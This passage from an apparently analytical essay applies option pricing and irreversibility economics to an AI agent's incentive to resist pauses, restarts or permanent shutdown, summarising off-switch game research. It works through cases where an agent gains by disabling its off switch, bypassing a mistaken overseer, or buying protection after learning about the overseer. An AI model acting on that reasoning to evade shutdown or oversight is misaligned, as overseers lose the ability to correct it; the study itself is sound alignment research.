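This limit is 40 hours when c is 1 and 17 hours when c is 4. If nothing changes, an agent that found the job worth starting won't quit later, because each hour of progress brings it closer to the reward and leaves fewer hours of work. It would quit only if it got bad news, such as finding that the job is longer than it thought.

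These figures assume that the agent notices a fatal error immediately. If it notices only at the end, it incurs the hourly cost for 18.1 discounted hours instead of 13.8, and the break-even cost falls to 2.5 per hour. Undetected mistakes therefore further reduce what the agent stands to lose.

With the usual interruption rate of 0.02 and an hourly cost of 1, the agent loses 18.5 from an immediate stop, compared with 30.1 with no hourly cost. The value of removing the risk falls much less, from 14.8 to 12.7. The agent bears the hourly cost with or without protection, so most of it cancels out when the agent compares the two.

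At an hourly cost of 3, the job is worth −4.8 to the agent with the risk of a stop and 3.6 without it. The agent wouldn't start the job with the risk in place, so it would lose nothing from a stop. But it would still give up as much as 3.6 to remove the risk, because the job would then be worth doing.

Running costs also make the agent willing to try to avoid interruption at a lower chance of success. At an hourly cost of 1, an attempt needs a 59% chance of success to be worthwhile, compared with 67% when work is free. At a cost of 3, any chance is enough, because the agent loses nothing if the attempt fails. The possible gain is small, though, so a modest penalty for trying would remove the incentive.

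### What the right to quit is worth

Firms face the same decision with factories and research projects. In *Abandonment Value and Capital Budgeting* (1967), Alexander Robichek and James Van Horne argued that firms should account for the option to quit when evaluating an investment. Their rule was to give up a project once its abandonment value (what the firm gets by quitting) exceeds the present value of its remaining earnings.

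Kensinger (1980), in *Project Abandonment as a Put Option*, treated the right to quit a project as a put option, which is a right to sell something at a set price. The option is worth more if the firm's equipment has other uses or if the project's earnings are more uncertain. Myers and Majd (1983), in *Calculating abandonment value using option pricing theory*, used the mathematics of traded options to value the right to quit. A revised version appeared in 1990.

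For an AI agent, the abandonment value is the value of whatever else it could do. Suppose it wants to quit the job worth −10 and start another worth 15. It loses nothing if the overseer only takes away the first job, but it loses 15 if the overseer switches it off permanently. An agent about to quit is therefore indifferent to a permanent stop only if it has nothing else it wants to do. A general-purpose agent with lasting goals may often have other things it wants to do.

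The model in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981), by Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman, is the closest match to a hard task for an agent. A firm pays for each of a project's many stages in turn and learns a little more about the final reward each time. It can quit at any point, but receives the reward only if it finishes.

Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected reward, and σ the standard deviation of the reward. Roberts and Weitzman assumed that the reward is normally distributed and that σ shrinks in proportion to C as the work proceeds. They proved that the firm should continue as long as

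C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],

where Y is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of Y over only those cases where Y is at least μ. It increases with μ, so there is a lowest expected reward at which continuing makes sense.

For example, suppose an agent faces an expected remaining cost of 50, with a standard deviation of 40, and we ignore discounting and interruptions. If the agent has to finish, it gains from the job only if the expected reward is above 50. If it may quit, it should continue as long as the expected reward is above about 26, because it can avoid the later costs if it learns that finishing would cost too much.

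| Expected reward | Value if the agent must finish | Value if it may quit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −30 | 0 (it quits) |
| 30 | −20 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 30 | 31.3 |

The last column also shows what the agent would lose if it were permanently stopped now. This loss stays close to zero for some distance above the quitting point. An agent may therefore have almost no reason to resist a stop even while it is still working on a job with poor prospects.

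For a given amount of uncertainty, a higher remaining cost raises the expected reward below which the agent should quit. But Roberts and Weitzman also found cases in which adding stages makes a project more valuable. This requires σ to be more than about 1.25 times C and the expected reward to be fairly close to the quitting point. In these cases, the extra stages add enough uncertainty that the right to quit is worth more than the stages cost.

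### When a harder task gives the agent more to lose

People rarely attempt a project with a one-in-ten chance of success unless the prize is large. If agents' rewards follow the same pattern, they may rise enough with difficulty to outweigh the lower odds. For jobs of equal length with no running costs, the loss and the price are both proportional to R · e^(−hT), the reward multiplied by the chance of avoiding a fatal error. A harder job therefore raises both if the reward grows by a larger factor than the chance of success shrinks.

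If the failure rate rises from zero to 0.03 per hour, the reward must be 35% larger to offset the added risk in a ten-hour job, and 4.5 times as large in a 50-hour job. If the harder job also costs more, the agent loses more from being stopped only if the gain in expected reward exceeds the added expected cost. An agent trained with the same reward for every solved task, easy or hard, would probably not meet these conditions. An agent that cares about the results of its work might, because some hard tasks, such as curing a disease, are worth far more than easy ones, such as correcting a typo.

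Progress through the hard part can also change whether an agent has an incentive to avoid interruption. With no risk of interruption, the earlier 20-hour job that costs 4 per hour is worth −10 at the start. An agent might still take it on by mistake or because someone insisted. The job is worth 34 by hour ten if it hasn't failed. The agent would have benefited from being stopped at the start, but now it has a lot to lose.

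Suppose an agent needs 20 hours to diagnose a fault and ten hours to repair it. The diagnosis is the hard stage, with a 20% chance of success that the agent learns about only at hour 20, and the repair is routine. Running costs are zero, and the discount and interruption rates are the usual 0.01 and 0.02. At the start, the agent would lose 8.1 from a permanent stop, compared with 40.7 for an equally long job that it is sure to get right. Once it has the right diagnosis, it would lose 74.1. An agent with the easy job would also lose 74.1 with ten hours left, because past difficulty doesn't affect the loss from a permanent stop when only the repair remains.

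Difficulty does matter if the overseer wipes the work, including the diagnosis, and restarts the job. If this happens only once and any later stop is permanent, the agent goes from 74.1 back to 40.7 on the easy job, a loss of 33.4. On the hard job, it goes from 74.1 back to 8.1, a loss of 66.0. The loss is nearly twice as large because the agent would probably fail to find the diagnosis again.

This effect depends on the agent having already succeeded at the hard part. Just before it learns whether its diagnosis is right, the agent loses only 6.7 from a restart, a fifth of the loss with the easy job. If the diagnosis is wrong, the agent gains 8.1 from a restart because it gets another try.

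## Uncertainty about the task and about what the overseer knows

An agent usually starts a task without knowing how well it will turn out. Suppose a task will prove worth 100 or −60 with equal chance, and the agent learns which partway through. The −60 might be a software update that breaks a working system. An agent that has to finish regardless expects 20, and one that may drop the task once it knows the truth expects 50. (These figures ignore discounting and running costs.)

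If the task becomes more uncertain but its average value stays the same, so that it will prove worth either 140 or −100, the committed agent still expects 20. The free agent now expects 70, because it keeps the larger gain and drops the task before suffering the larger loss. A permanent stop before the task's value is known therefore reduces the free agent's expected value by 70 instead of 50, while the committed agent's falls by 20 in both cases.

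Uncertainty has this effect only if what the agent learns could change what it does. Outcomes of 30 and 10 also average 20, but the agent would finish the task either way, so the option to quit adds nothing and the agent loses 20 if it is stopped.

An agent would also give up more to remove the risk of interruption when the option value is higher. If the truth takes ten hours to emerge and interruptions arrive at the usual rate of 0.02 per hour, the agent has an 18% chance of being stopped before it learns the truth. The committed agent would give up 3.6 for protection over those ten hours. The free agent would give up 9.1 with the original outcomes and 12.7 with the wider ones.

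### Learning by working and learning by waiting

Pindyck (1993), in *Investments of uncertain cost*, distinguished technical uncertainty, which a firm can resolve only by doing the work, from input cost uncertainty, which resolves even while the firm waits. Input cost uncertainty covers changes in prices and regulations.

Pindyck gives a small example of each. In the technical one, a project pays 2.8 and its first phase costs 1. That phase has a 50% chance of completing the project. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing 4. The expected cost of finishing is 3, so a firm that must finish expects to lose 0.2. A firm that can quit after the first phase expects to earn 0.5 × 2.8 − 1, or 0.4, and should start. In the other example, a project pays 3.2 and costs 3 today, but next period it will cost either 2 or 4 with equal probability. Starting now earns 0.2, while waiting and building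 only if the cost falls earns an average of 0.5 × (3.2 − 2), or 0.6.

A permanent stop costs the firm 0.4 in the technical case and 0.6 in the price case. In the technical case, a one-period pause only delays the payoff, because the firm learns nothing about a technical problem by waiting. In the price case, the firm would have paused anyway to let prices settle.

The gap can be large. Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982, when changing regulations made construction costs hard to predict. A completed plant was worth about $2,000 per kilowatt, and the average expected cost was $1,435. If costs had been certain, the right to build would have been worth $121 per kilowatt, and the utility should have kept building. At the top of his range for input cost uncertainty, with no technical uncertainty, the right was worth $465. Yet the utility should have halted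 even plants that were 40% complete, if halting was free and work could resume later. A permanent ban would then have cost the utility nearly four times as much as under certainty, while a temporary halt would have cost it nothing.

An AI agent looking for a bug faces technical uncertainty, because only more searching will show how hard the bug is to find. An agent drafting a contract while the client is still negotiating the terms is in a position closer to the utility's. It would lose a lot if stopped permanently, but may benefit from a pause.

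### Not knowing how long the task will take

Uncertainty about a task's length raises one of the two measures of the loss from a stop and lowers the other, at least for jobs of moderate length. We can compare the usual 50-hour job, where all the reward comes at the end, with two jobs that also last 50 hours on average. One takes either 10 or 90 hours, with even odds. The other has the same chance of finishing in every hour, however long the agent has already worked, so its length follows an exponential distribution.

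| Length of the job | Chance of finishing before a stop | Loss if stopped now | Price of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 hours | 37% | 22.3 | 38.3 |
| 10 or 90 hours | 49% | 40.4 | 25.2 |
| Exponential, average 50 hours | 50% | 40.0 | 26.7 |

For the exponential job, with a finishing rate of μ = 0.02 per hour, the formulas are

V = R · μ / (μ + r + λ)

price = R · μ / (μ + r) − R · μ / (μ + r + λ).

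The loss is larger for the uncertain jobs because discounting and the risk of a stop both take a constant percentage of what remains each hour. Finishing 40 hours early therefore helps the agent more than finishing 40 hours late hurts it. Economists have studied the same effect in choices between a prize at a fixed date and the same prize at a random date with the same average. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) calls it a standard result that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility prefers the random date. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) traces the preference to the shape of the discount function, which falls steeply at first and then flattens.

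People don't reliably choose this way. *Monotone additive statistics* reports an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which subjects made five choices between a random date and a fixed one, and 84.7% preferred each at least once. An agent that learned its attitude to delay from people might not follow the formula either.

Protection is worth less because the danger is now mostly in the long versions of the job, where the reward is already small. Protection is worth 16.4 if the job takes 10 hours and 33.9 if it takes 90. Both values are below the 38.3 for a job known to take 50 hours, which is close to the peak. For very long jobs the effect reverses. With the exponential distribution, uncertainty about length makes protection worth more once the average exceeds about 145 hours. At an average of 200 hours, protection is worth 19.0, compared with 13.3 for a job of exactly 200 hours.

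The agent's incentives also change with what it learns as it works. In the 10-or-90-hour job, the agent would lose 54.5 from an immediate stop just before hour ten, when it may be about to finish. If it doesn't finish, it knows it has 80 hours to go, and its loss from an immediate stop drops to 9.1, while the value of removing the risk doubles from 17.9 to 35.9. An agent that discovers its job is much longer than it hoped therefore has less reason to resist a stop order that has already arrived, and more reason to prevent future ones. With the exponential job, neither number changes until the agent finishes, because the time already worked gives no information about how much is left.

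### When the overseer knows the answer

The stops considered so far have been random, in that they didn't depend on whether the task was worth doing. But overseers generally have reasons for stopping an agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an overseer who can switch the agent off and who knows something the agent doesn't.

A robot can take an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch; it can propose the action and wait; or it can switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff because the robot's only goal is to benefit the human.

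| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would let it go on |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | U | U |
| Proposes and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the chance that the human lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is what it expects from waiting, minus what it expects from the better of the other two moves:

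Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action exactly when U isn't negative, so the formula becomes

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is then never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. For the task worth 100 or −60, Δ = 50 − 20 = 30.

That 30 is also the amount by which the right to quit raised the task's value at the start of this section. Mathematically, the incentive to wait is the value of an abandonment option, except that the overseer holds the option and uses it on the agent's behalf. The agent would give up as much as 30 to keep the switch working, so removing the risk of being stopped is worth −30 to it. With outcomes of 140 and −100, it would give up as much as 50, because the uncertainty that made a random stop worse for the agent also makes an informed stop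 more valuable to it.

The human's knowledge does all the work here. If the human presses the switch at random, waiting is never better than the robot's best alternative. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive into two parts:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as U rises. When μ is positive, the subtracted term is the expected loss from a stop unrelated to U, such as a lightning strike. The other term is the value added by the human's judgment. With a rational human, a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 80 (the same as in the two-outcome task), the judgment adds 30.9, the random-stop term subtracts 8.0, and Δ is 22.9.

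The result also depends on the shared goal. An agent that wants the task finished whatever the human thinks of it gets no benefit from the human's knowledge, and an informed stop costs it as much as a random one. The argument therefore covers uncertainty about what is good for the overseer. An agent that is unsure only whether it will reach a goal of its own gains from the overseer's judgment only where that judgment happens to serve its goal. (Thorstad's point that a stop request carries information is related, and comes later.)

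### Overseers who make mistakes

The more often the person at the switch is wrong, the less an agent gains by letting that person decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off-switch.

Suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever way the task would turn out. If the agent can't discover the truth for itself, waiting is worth

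0.5 · (1 − ε) · 100 − 0.5 · ε · 60 = 50 − 80ε.

Going ahead without asking is worth 20, so waiting is better as long as the overseer's error rate, ε, is below 30/80, or 0.375. This means an overseer who is wrong a third of the time is still worth consulting. With outcomes of 140 and −100, the limit rises to about 0.417.

Suppose instead that the agent can find out the truth by doing the work and then drop a bad task. It can get 50 alone, so a perfect overseer adds nothing. A mistaken approval does no harm, because the agent can still quit, but each mistaken stop loses the agent 100. Leaving the switch in place is therefore worth 50 − 50ε.

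| Overseer's error rate | Value of the switch to an agent that can't find out the truth | Value of the switch to an agent that can |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 5% | 26 | −2.5 |
| 20% | 14 | −10 |
| 37.5% | 0 | −18.8 |
| 50% (random) | −10 | −25 |

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the switch is the robot's only source of information. They concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

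Confidence has a similar effect even when the agent can't be certain. If the agent thinks there is a probability q that the task is worth 100, waiting beats acting when

ε < 60(1 − q) / (100q + 60(1 − q)).

At even odds, this gives the 37.5% found above. At 90% confidence, the agent tolerates an error rate of only 6.3%, and at 99% confidence, 0.6%.

Neth (2025) makes the same objection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, using the example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the hotel's value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking a perfectly reliable user first has an expected value of 40.5, so asking is no longer better once about 1.2% of the answers are misleading. Staying below that rate is hard because users may mishear, lie or deceive themselves.

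This is consistent with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an agent that maximises expected utility, and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, can't expect to lose by learning before it decides. Neth argues that an agent that defers also gives up the right to disregard what it learns. In the two-outcome task with an error rate of 40%, deferring is worth 18, while hearing the overseer's answer and then choosing freely is worth 20, because the agent would go ahead whatever the answer was.

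Neth's other objection is that an agent might not want to learn. An agent can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst case, lacks precise probabilities, or isn't sure it will update correctly. The last group could be large, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general. This objection depends on how particular agents will reason, and little is known about that. The objection about misleading answers requires only a confident agent and a fallible overseer, so it matters more for ordinary tasks.

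Neth accepts that a well-informed agent can sensibly overrule a mistaken overseer, but he worries that the agent's confidence may itself be the mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function. The faulty agent believes that a certain action is good in every case, although half the time it would leave the human 50 worse off. The agent sees nothing relevant in a stop instruction, so it carries on. In the terms used here, it believes both outcomes are positive, and its Δ is zero. Carey found that hard-wiring the agent to obey the instruction made the arrangement worthwhile for the human again, but only if the agent could not avoid situations in which the instruction could reach it.

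*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that it unrealistically has an irrational human pick the worst option on purpose. In their version, the human reasons well but within limits, and the robot learns what the human wants from stated preferences. They prove that the robot stays under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about those preferences. This is because an agent that replaces the two-outcome task's "100 or −60" with its best single estimate, 20, expects no benefit from asking and some risk of being stopped by mistake.

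Asking also takes time. If the overseer replies after 16 hours, waiting for a perfect answer is worth 42.6 at even odds and the usual discount rate, far more than the 20 from going ahead. At 90% confidence, waiting is worth 76.7 and going ahead 84, so the agent wouldn't ask even an overseer who never made mistakes.

### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. It keeps the shared goal and the rational human, but gives each player a private observation.

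In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth zero:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
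|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell which code it has. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The expected payoff under this policy is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only with modern code. The human then knows the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and refuses it only on version 1.0. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. An assistant acting in the human's interests therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

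Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without lowering the shared payoff if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can lead the assistant to defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the whole number, the assistant acts alone on one of the two types of code. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the human's better information lets the two divide the work more effectively.

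So an agent that bypasses its overseer isn't necessarily working against the overseer's interests. But Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in such a model may not capture everything the human cares about, so the policy that maximises it could still be bad.

### Do long tasks give agents more private information?

None of these papers tests whether longer tasks give agents more private information, but longer tasks probably often do. During a 50-hour task, an agent may read thousands of files, run tests and reject several approaches, while its overseer sees only a progress report. The agent could then become more confident that the work is good, and the overseer more likely to misjudge it.

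Suppose that at the start the agent thinks the two-outcome task is equally likely to go well or badly, and the overseer is wrong 5% of the time. The switch is then worth 26 to the agent. Late in the task, the agent is 90% confident of a good outcome and the overseer's error rate has risen to 15%. Waiting for the overseer is now worth 75.6 and acting alone is worth 84, so the agent would give up as much as 8.4 to remove the switch. That is much less than the 84 it would lose if it were certain to be stopped, because an overseer who is right 85% of the time still prevents some bad outcomes.

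The nearest evidence is a 1991 finance model by Jeffrey MacKie-Mason, which Pindyck mentions. In it, investors pay for a project and managers decide whether to continue it. When the two learn different things about its cost and have conflicting interests, they abandon too many projects. If overseers of AI agents stopped too many good tasks because they knew less, the agents would have more reason to avoid interruption. The roles aren't quite the same, though, because in a company the better-informed party often decides whether to quit.

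There are two reasons to doubt the inference. First, an agent can report what it has learned, and Garber and colleagues show that if it can pass on everything it observed, always deferring is again among the best policies. A partial report doesn't guarantee this, because in some of their examples allowing slightly more communication leads the agent to defer less. Second, a longer task gives the overseer time to learn things the agent can't see, such as a budget cut or a change in what the customer wants. Like changes in Pindyck's input costs, such news arrives whether or not the agent is working, and it makes a late stop order more informative.

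Difficulty probably also has opposing effects on the incentive to avoid interruption. A hard task leaves the agent less sure that its work is good, which makes a competent overseer more valuable to it. But the overseer may also find the work harder to judge, which would reduce that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that designers can make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but that the robot then produces less value. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose between.

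Most of these models have only one round, so they can't show how the incentive changes over a long task. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) and Garber and colleagues both leave repeated exchanges to future work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the partially observable game to several steps, but its purpose is to design an agent that keeps the switch working, rather than to show how an ordinary agent's incentive changes as the number of steps grows.

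## Irreversibility: pauses, restarts and permanent stops

Suppose the agent is 40 hours into its 50-hour job, with a reward of 100 due at the end and no further risk of interruption. At the usual discount rate, the reward is now worth 90.5 to the agent. If the overseer pauses the job for ten hours, the reward is 20 hours away instead of ten, and the agent loses 8.6. If the overseer wipes the work and restarts the job, the reward is 50 hours away and the agent loses 29.8. If the overseer stops the job permanently, the agent loses all 90.5.

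| Hours worked | Loss from a ten-hour pause | Loss from a restart | Loss from a permanent stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 0 | 60.7 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 77.9 |
| 40 | 8.6 | 29.8 | 90.5 |
| 49 | 9.4 | 38.4 | 99.0 |

The loss here depends more on the kind of stop than on how many hours of work remain. At any point in the job, a permanent stop causes over ten times the loss of a ten-hour pause, whereas going from 50 hours left to one hour left raises the loss from a permanent stop by less than two thirds.

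Pauses, restarts and permanent stops all delay the reward, and a permanent stop delays it forever. A restart after 40 hours of work postpones the reward by 40 hours, just as a 40-hour pause would. If the agent has running costs, the restart is worse than the pause because the agent incurs them again while redoing the work. At discount rate r, a delay of D hours reduces the continuation value by a share 1 − e^(−rD), however much work remains.

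A patient agent therefore has little reason to avoid a pause and a strong reason to avoid a permanent stop. At a discount rate of 0.001 per hour, the losses at hour 40 are 1.0 for the pause, 3.9 for the restart and 99.0 for the permanent stop.

The value of removing the risk follows the same order. At the start of the job, with an interruption every 50 hours of work on average, the agent would give up 38.3 for protection if every interruption were permanent, 14.4 if each one restarted the job, and 5.5 if each were a ten-hour pause.

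### Saved progress

Restarts do far more damage in long jobs. Suppose every interruption sends the agent back to the beginning. An attempt at a T-hour job succeeds with probability e^(−λT), so the agent needs e^(λT) attempts on average, and all but one of them end in an interruption. Interruptions arrive once every 1/λ hours, so the expected time to finish is

(e^(λT) − 1) / λ.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) proves a more general version that includes the time for saving and recovery. At the usual interruption rate, a 50-hour job takes 86 hours on average and a 200-hour job takes about 2,680 hours.

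Not knowing the job's length makes this worse. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) shows that, with restarts, extremely long completion times can be fairly common even when very long jobs and very long gaps between interruptions are rare. Suppose the job's length follows an exponential distribution with an average of 50 hours, and each restart repeats the same job. The expected completion time is then infinite, because the rare, very long jobs need so many attempts.

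Saving the work prevents most of this. Saving often uses up time, while saving rarely means repeating more work after each interruption. J. W. Young published a rule for the best interval in 1974, and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let δ be the time a save takes, τ the working time between saves, and m the mean time between interruptions. Between two interruptions, the agent saves about m/τ times, which takes mδ/τ hours. The next interruption arrives, on average, halfway between two saves, so the agent repeats τ/2 hours of work. The total,

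mδ/τ + τ/2,

is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

τ = √(2δm).

If a save takes 0.1 hours and interruptions come every 50 hours, the agent should save every 3.2 hours. It then repeats about 1.6 hours of work after each interruption and spends another 1.6 hours saving between interruptions. The 3.2-hour figure comes from an approximation that requires saving to be quick compared with the time between interruptions. The exact equation in Aupy and colleagues' paper gives 3.1 hours.

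Young's rule doesn't depend on the job's length. Without saves, an interruption can set a 50-hour job back by up to 50 hours and a 200-hour job by up to 200. With saves, it sets either job back by 1.6 hours on average. A longer job still has more interruptions, but with saves the total time grows in proportion to the job's length instead of exponentially.

| Length of the job | Expected time, restarting from the beginning | Expected time, restarting from the last save |
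|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| 50 hours | 86 hours | 53 hours |
| 200 hours | 2,680 hours | 213 hours |

For the agent at hour 40, saving reduces the average loss per restart from 29.8 to 1.4. At the start of the job, the agent would give up about 2 to rule out restarts, compared with 14.4 without saving. Saving helps even more in the earlier example of a difficult diagnosis, where the agent lost 66 in a restart. With the diagnosis saved, the agent repeats only some of the routine repair.

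An overseer may interrupt an agent over a mistake made hours earlier. The newest save then contains the mistake too, so the agent has to go back to an earlier one. Aupy and colleagues prove that, if the agent keeps all its saves, the delay adds to the loss but doesn't change how often it should save. If overseers take five hours on average to notice a mistake, the agent loses about 6.6 hours to each such interruption, compared with 1.6 if they notice immediately.

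Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested a similar rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although they studied the model's own errors, not stops by an overseer. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps and got about 5% of steps wrong. After every k steps, a program checked the result, and the model redid the whole segment if it was wrong. The best k is roughly √(c/ε), where c is the number of model calls a check is equivalent to and ε is the error rate. Young's factor of 2 disappears because an error is found only at the end of a segment, so the model loses the whole segment instead of half. When a check was equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the interval that used the fewest calls in total, counting checks, was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, of the intervals tested, as the rule had predicted.

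### What a save doesn't restore

Saving preserves the agent's work, but circumstances may change during the stop. With a tight deadline, a short pause can be as bad for the agent as a permanent stop. Suppose the 50-hour job must be ready by hour 55. At hour 40, the agent has five hours to spare. A five-hour pause reduces the job's value to the agent by 4.4, but a six-hour pause reduces it by the full 90.5, because the agent finishes too late to earn anything.

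Opportunities can also disappear gradually. If there is a 5% chance per hour that a rival finishes first and makes the work worthless, the agent's expected value at hour 40 is only 54.9. A ten-hour pause then lowers that value by 24.8, nearly three times the loss without the rival, even though the value was lower to begin with.

The overseer may also change the agent's goal during the pause. If the agent then stops working towards its old goal, the pause is equivalent to a permanent stop by the standard of that goal. If the agent at hour 40 thinks there is a 20% chance of this, its expected loss from a ten-hour pause is 25.0 instead of 8.6. At 26%, the pause is as bad as a restart. The same figures apply to a pause that the overseer might never lift. An agent's incentive to avoid a pause therefore depends heavily on what it expects to happen during the pause. If its goal is to do what the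 overseer currently wants, it loses nothing from new instructions beyond the delay.

### The irreversibility effect

Economists have a standard argument for delaying irreversible steps. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with two periods. A planner either develops land now or preserves it, and learns before the second period what each use will be worth. The planner can still develop preserved land later, but can't undo development.

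Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits in the two periods, with 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land. The two choices are worth

preserve now: B₁(0) + E[max(B₂(0), B₂(1))]

develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)].

A planner who ignores the coming information would replace the expected maximum in the first line with the larger of the two expected values, which is never higher and often lower. The difference is an option value, as in the earlier examples of tasks that an agent may drop. The OECD calls it quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The prospect of learning makes the planner less willing to take the irreversible step now, which is known as the irreversibility effect. Fisher shows that this option value is formally the same as the value Dixit and Pindyck assign to postponing an investment.

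The argument gives an overseer a reason to pause an agent early. Suppose an agent is about to move a company's records to a new system and delete the old one, after which a pause can't prevent the harm from a bad move. Moving today brings an immediate benefit of 5. From tomorrow, the new system will be worth either 60, with a probability of 60%, or −70, with a probability of 40%, and the overseer will find out which overnight. Letting the agent go ahead is worth 5 + (0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 70), or 13. Pausing it for a day is worth 0.6 × 60, or 36, because the overseer can cancel the move if the system turns out to be harmful. An overseer who ignored the chance to learn would value the pause at only 8 and let the agent go ahead.

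An agent that shares the overseer's goal also gains 23 from the pause. An agent rewarded only for completing the move faces a 40% chance that the pause will turn into a cancellation. When the irreversible step comes last, as it does here, the overseer has the most reason to pause at the point where this second agent has the most to lose.

A pause helps the overseer only if they learn something by waiting, as with Pindyck's input costs. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates learning by waiting from learning by doing. It models the regulation of a firm, such as an AI company, that can't reverse its expansion of a risky technology. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may ignore some of the harm or receive too much of the gain. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm can expand in each period and updating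 the cap as information arrives. The regulator does at least as well if the firm expands more slowly than the cap allows. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also finds that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time.

For a single agent, the equivalent might be a daily limit on deletions or payments while the rest of its work continues. That would disrupt the agent's work less than a full pause would, while preserving much of the overseer's option to intervene.

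The irreversibility effect has exceptions, particularly when the decision is how much to do rather than whether to do it. In *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, De Lara (2009) uses a sufficient condition for the effect: later information becomes less valuable as the first step gets larger. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when the decision-maker strongly dislikes uneven benefits over time. Precaution can also have irreversible costs, as De Lara notes in a review of work on environmental policy. If pausing an agent loses a customer for good, the overseer risks a permanent loss whether they pause it or let it continue.

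### Irreversible steps by the agent

An agent that is still learning about its situation has the same reason to delay steps it can't undo. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) calculate how often a robot should ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. Their robot tries to preserve people's ability to reach whatever goals they have. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and discounts each step by 1%, the robot should ask once. This raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the person may reject a correct order by mistake.

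Disabling an off switch can also be irreversible, since the agent can't recover what it spent or undo being caught. Suppose that at the start of the 50-hour job, an agent can spend 20 on complete protection from permanent stops. Its overseer may never stop agents, or may stop them at a rate of 0.04 per hour. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the agent will learn which is true after five hours.

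| Agent's plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never buy protection | 34.4 |
| Buy now | 40.7 |
| Wait five hours, then buy only if the overseer stops agents | 47.4 |

Waiting is best because half the time the agent learns that it doesn't need protection. Saklakov's agent had nothing to learn, so it didn't have this reason to wait.

An agent that waits to learn more about the overseer also risks being permanently stopped before it learns anything. If learning takes more than about 19 hours, the agent does better to resist immediately. So uncertainty about the overseer delays resistance only if the agent expects to resolve it fairly soon.

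### An agent that accepts a pause but not destruction

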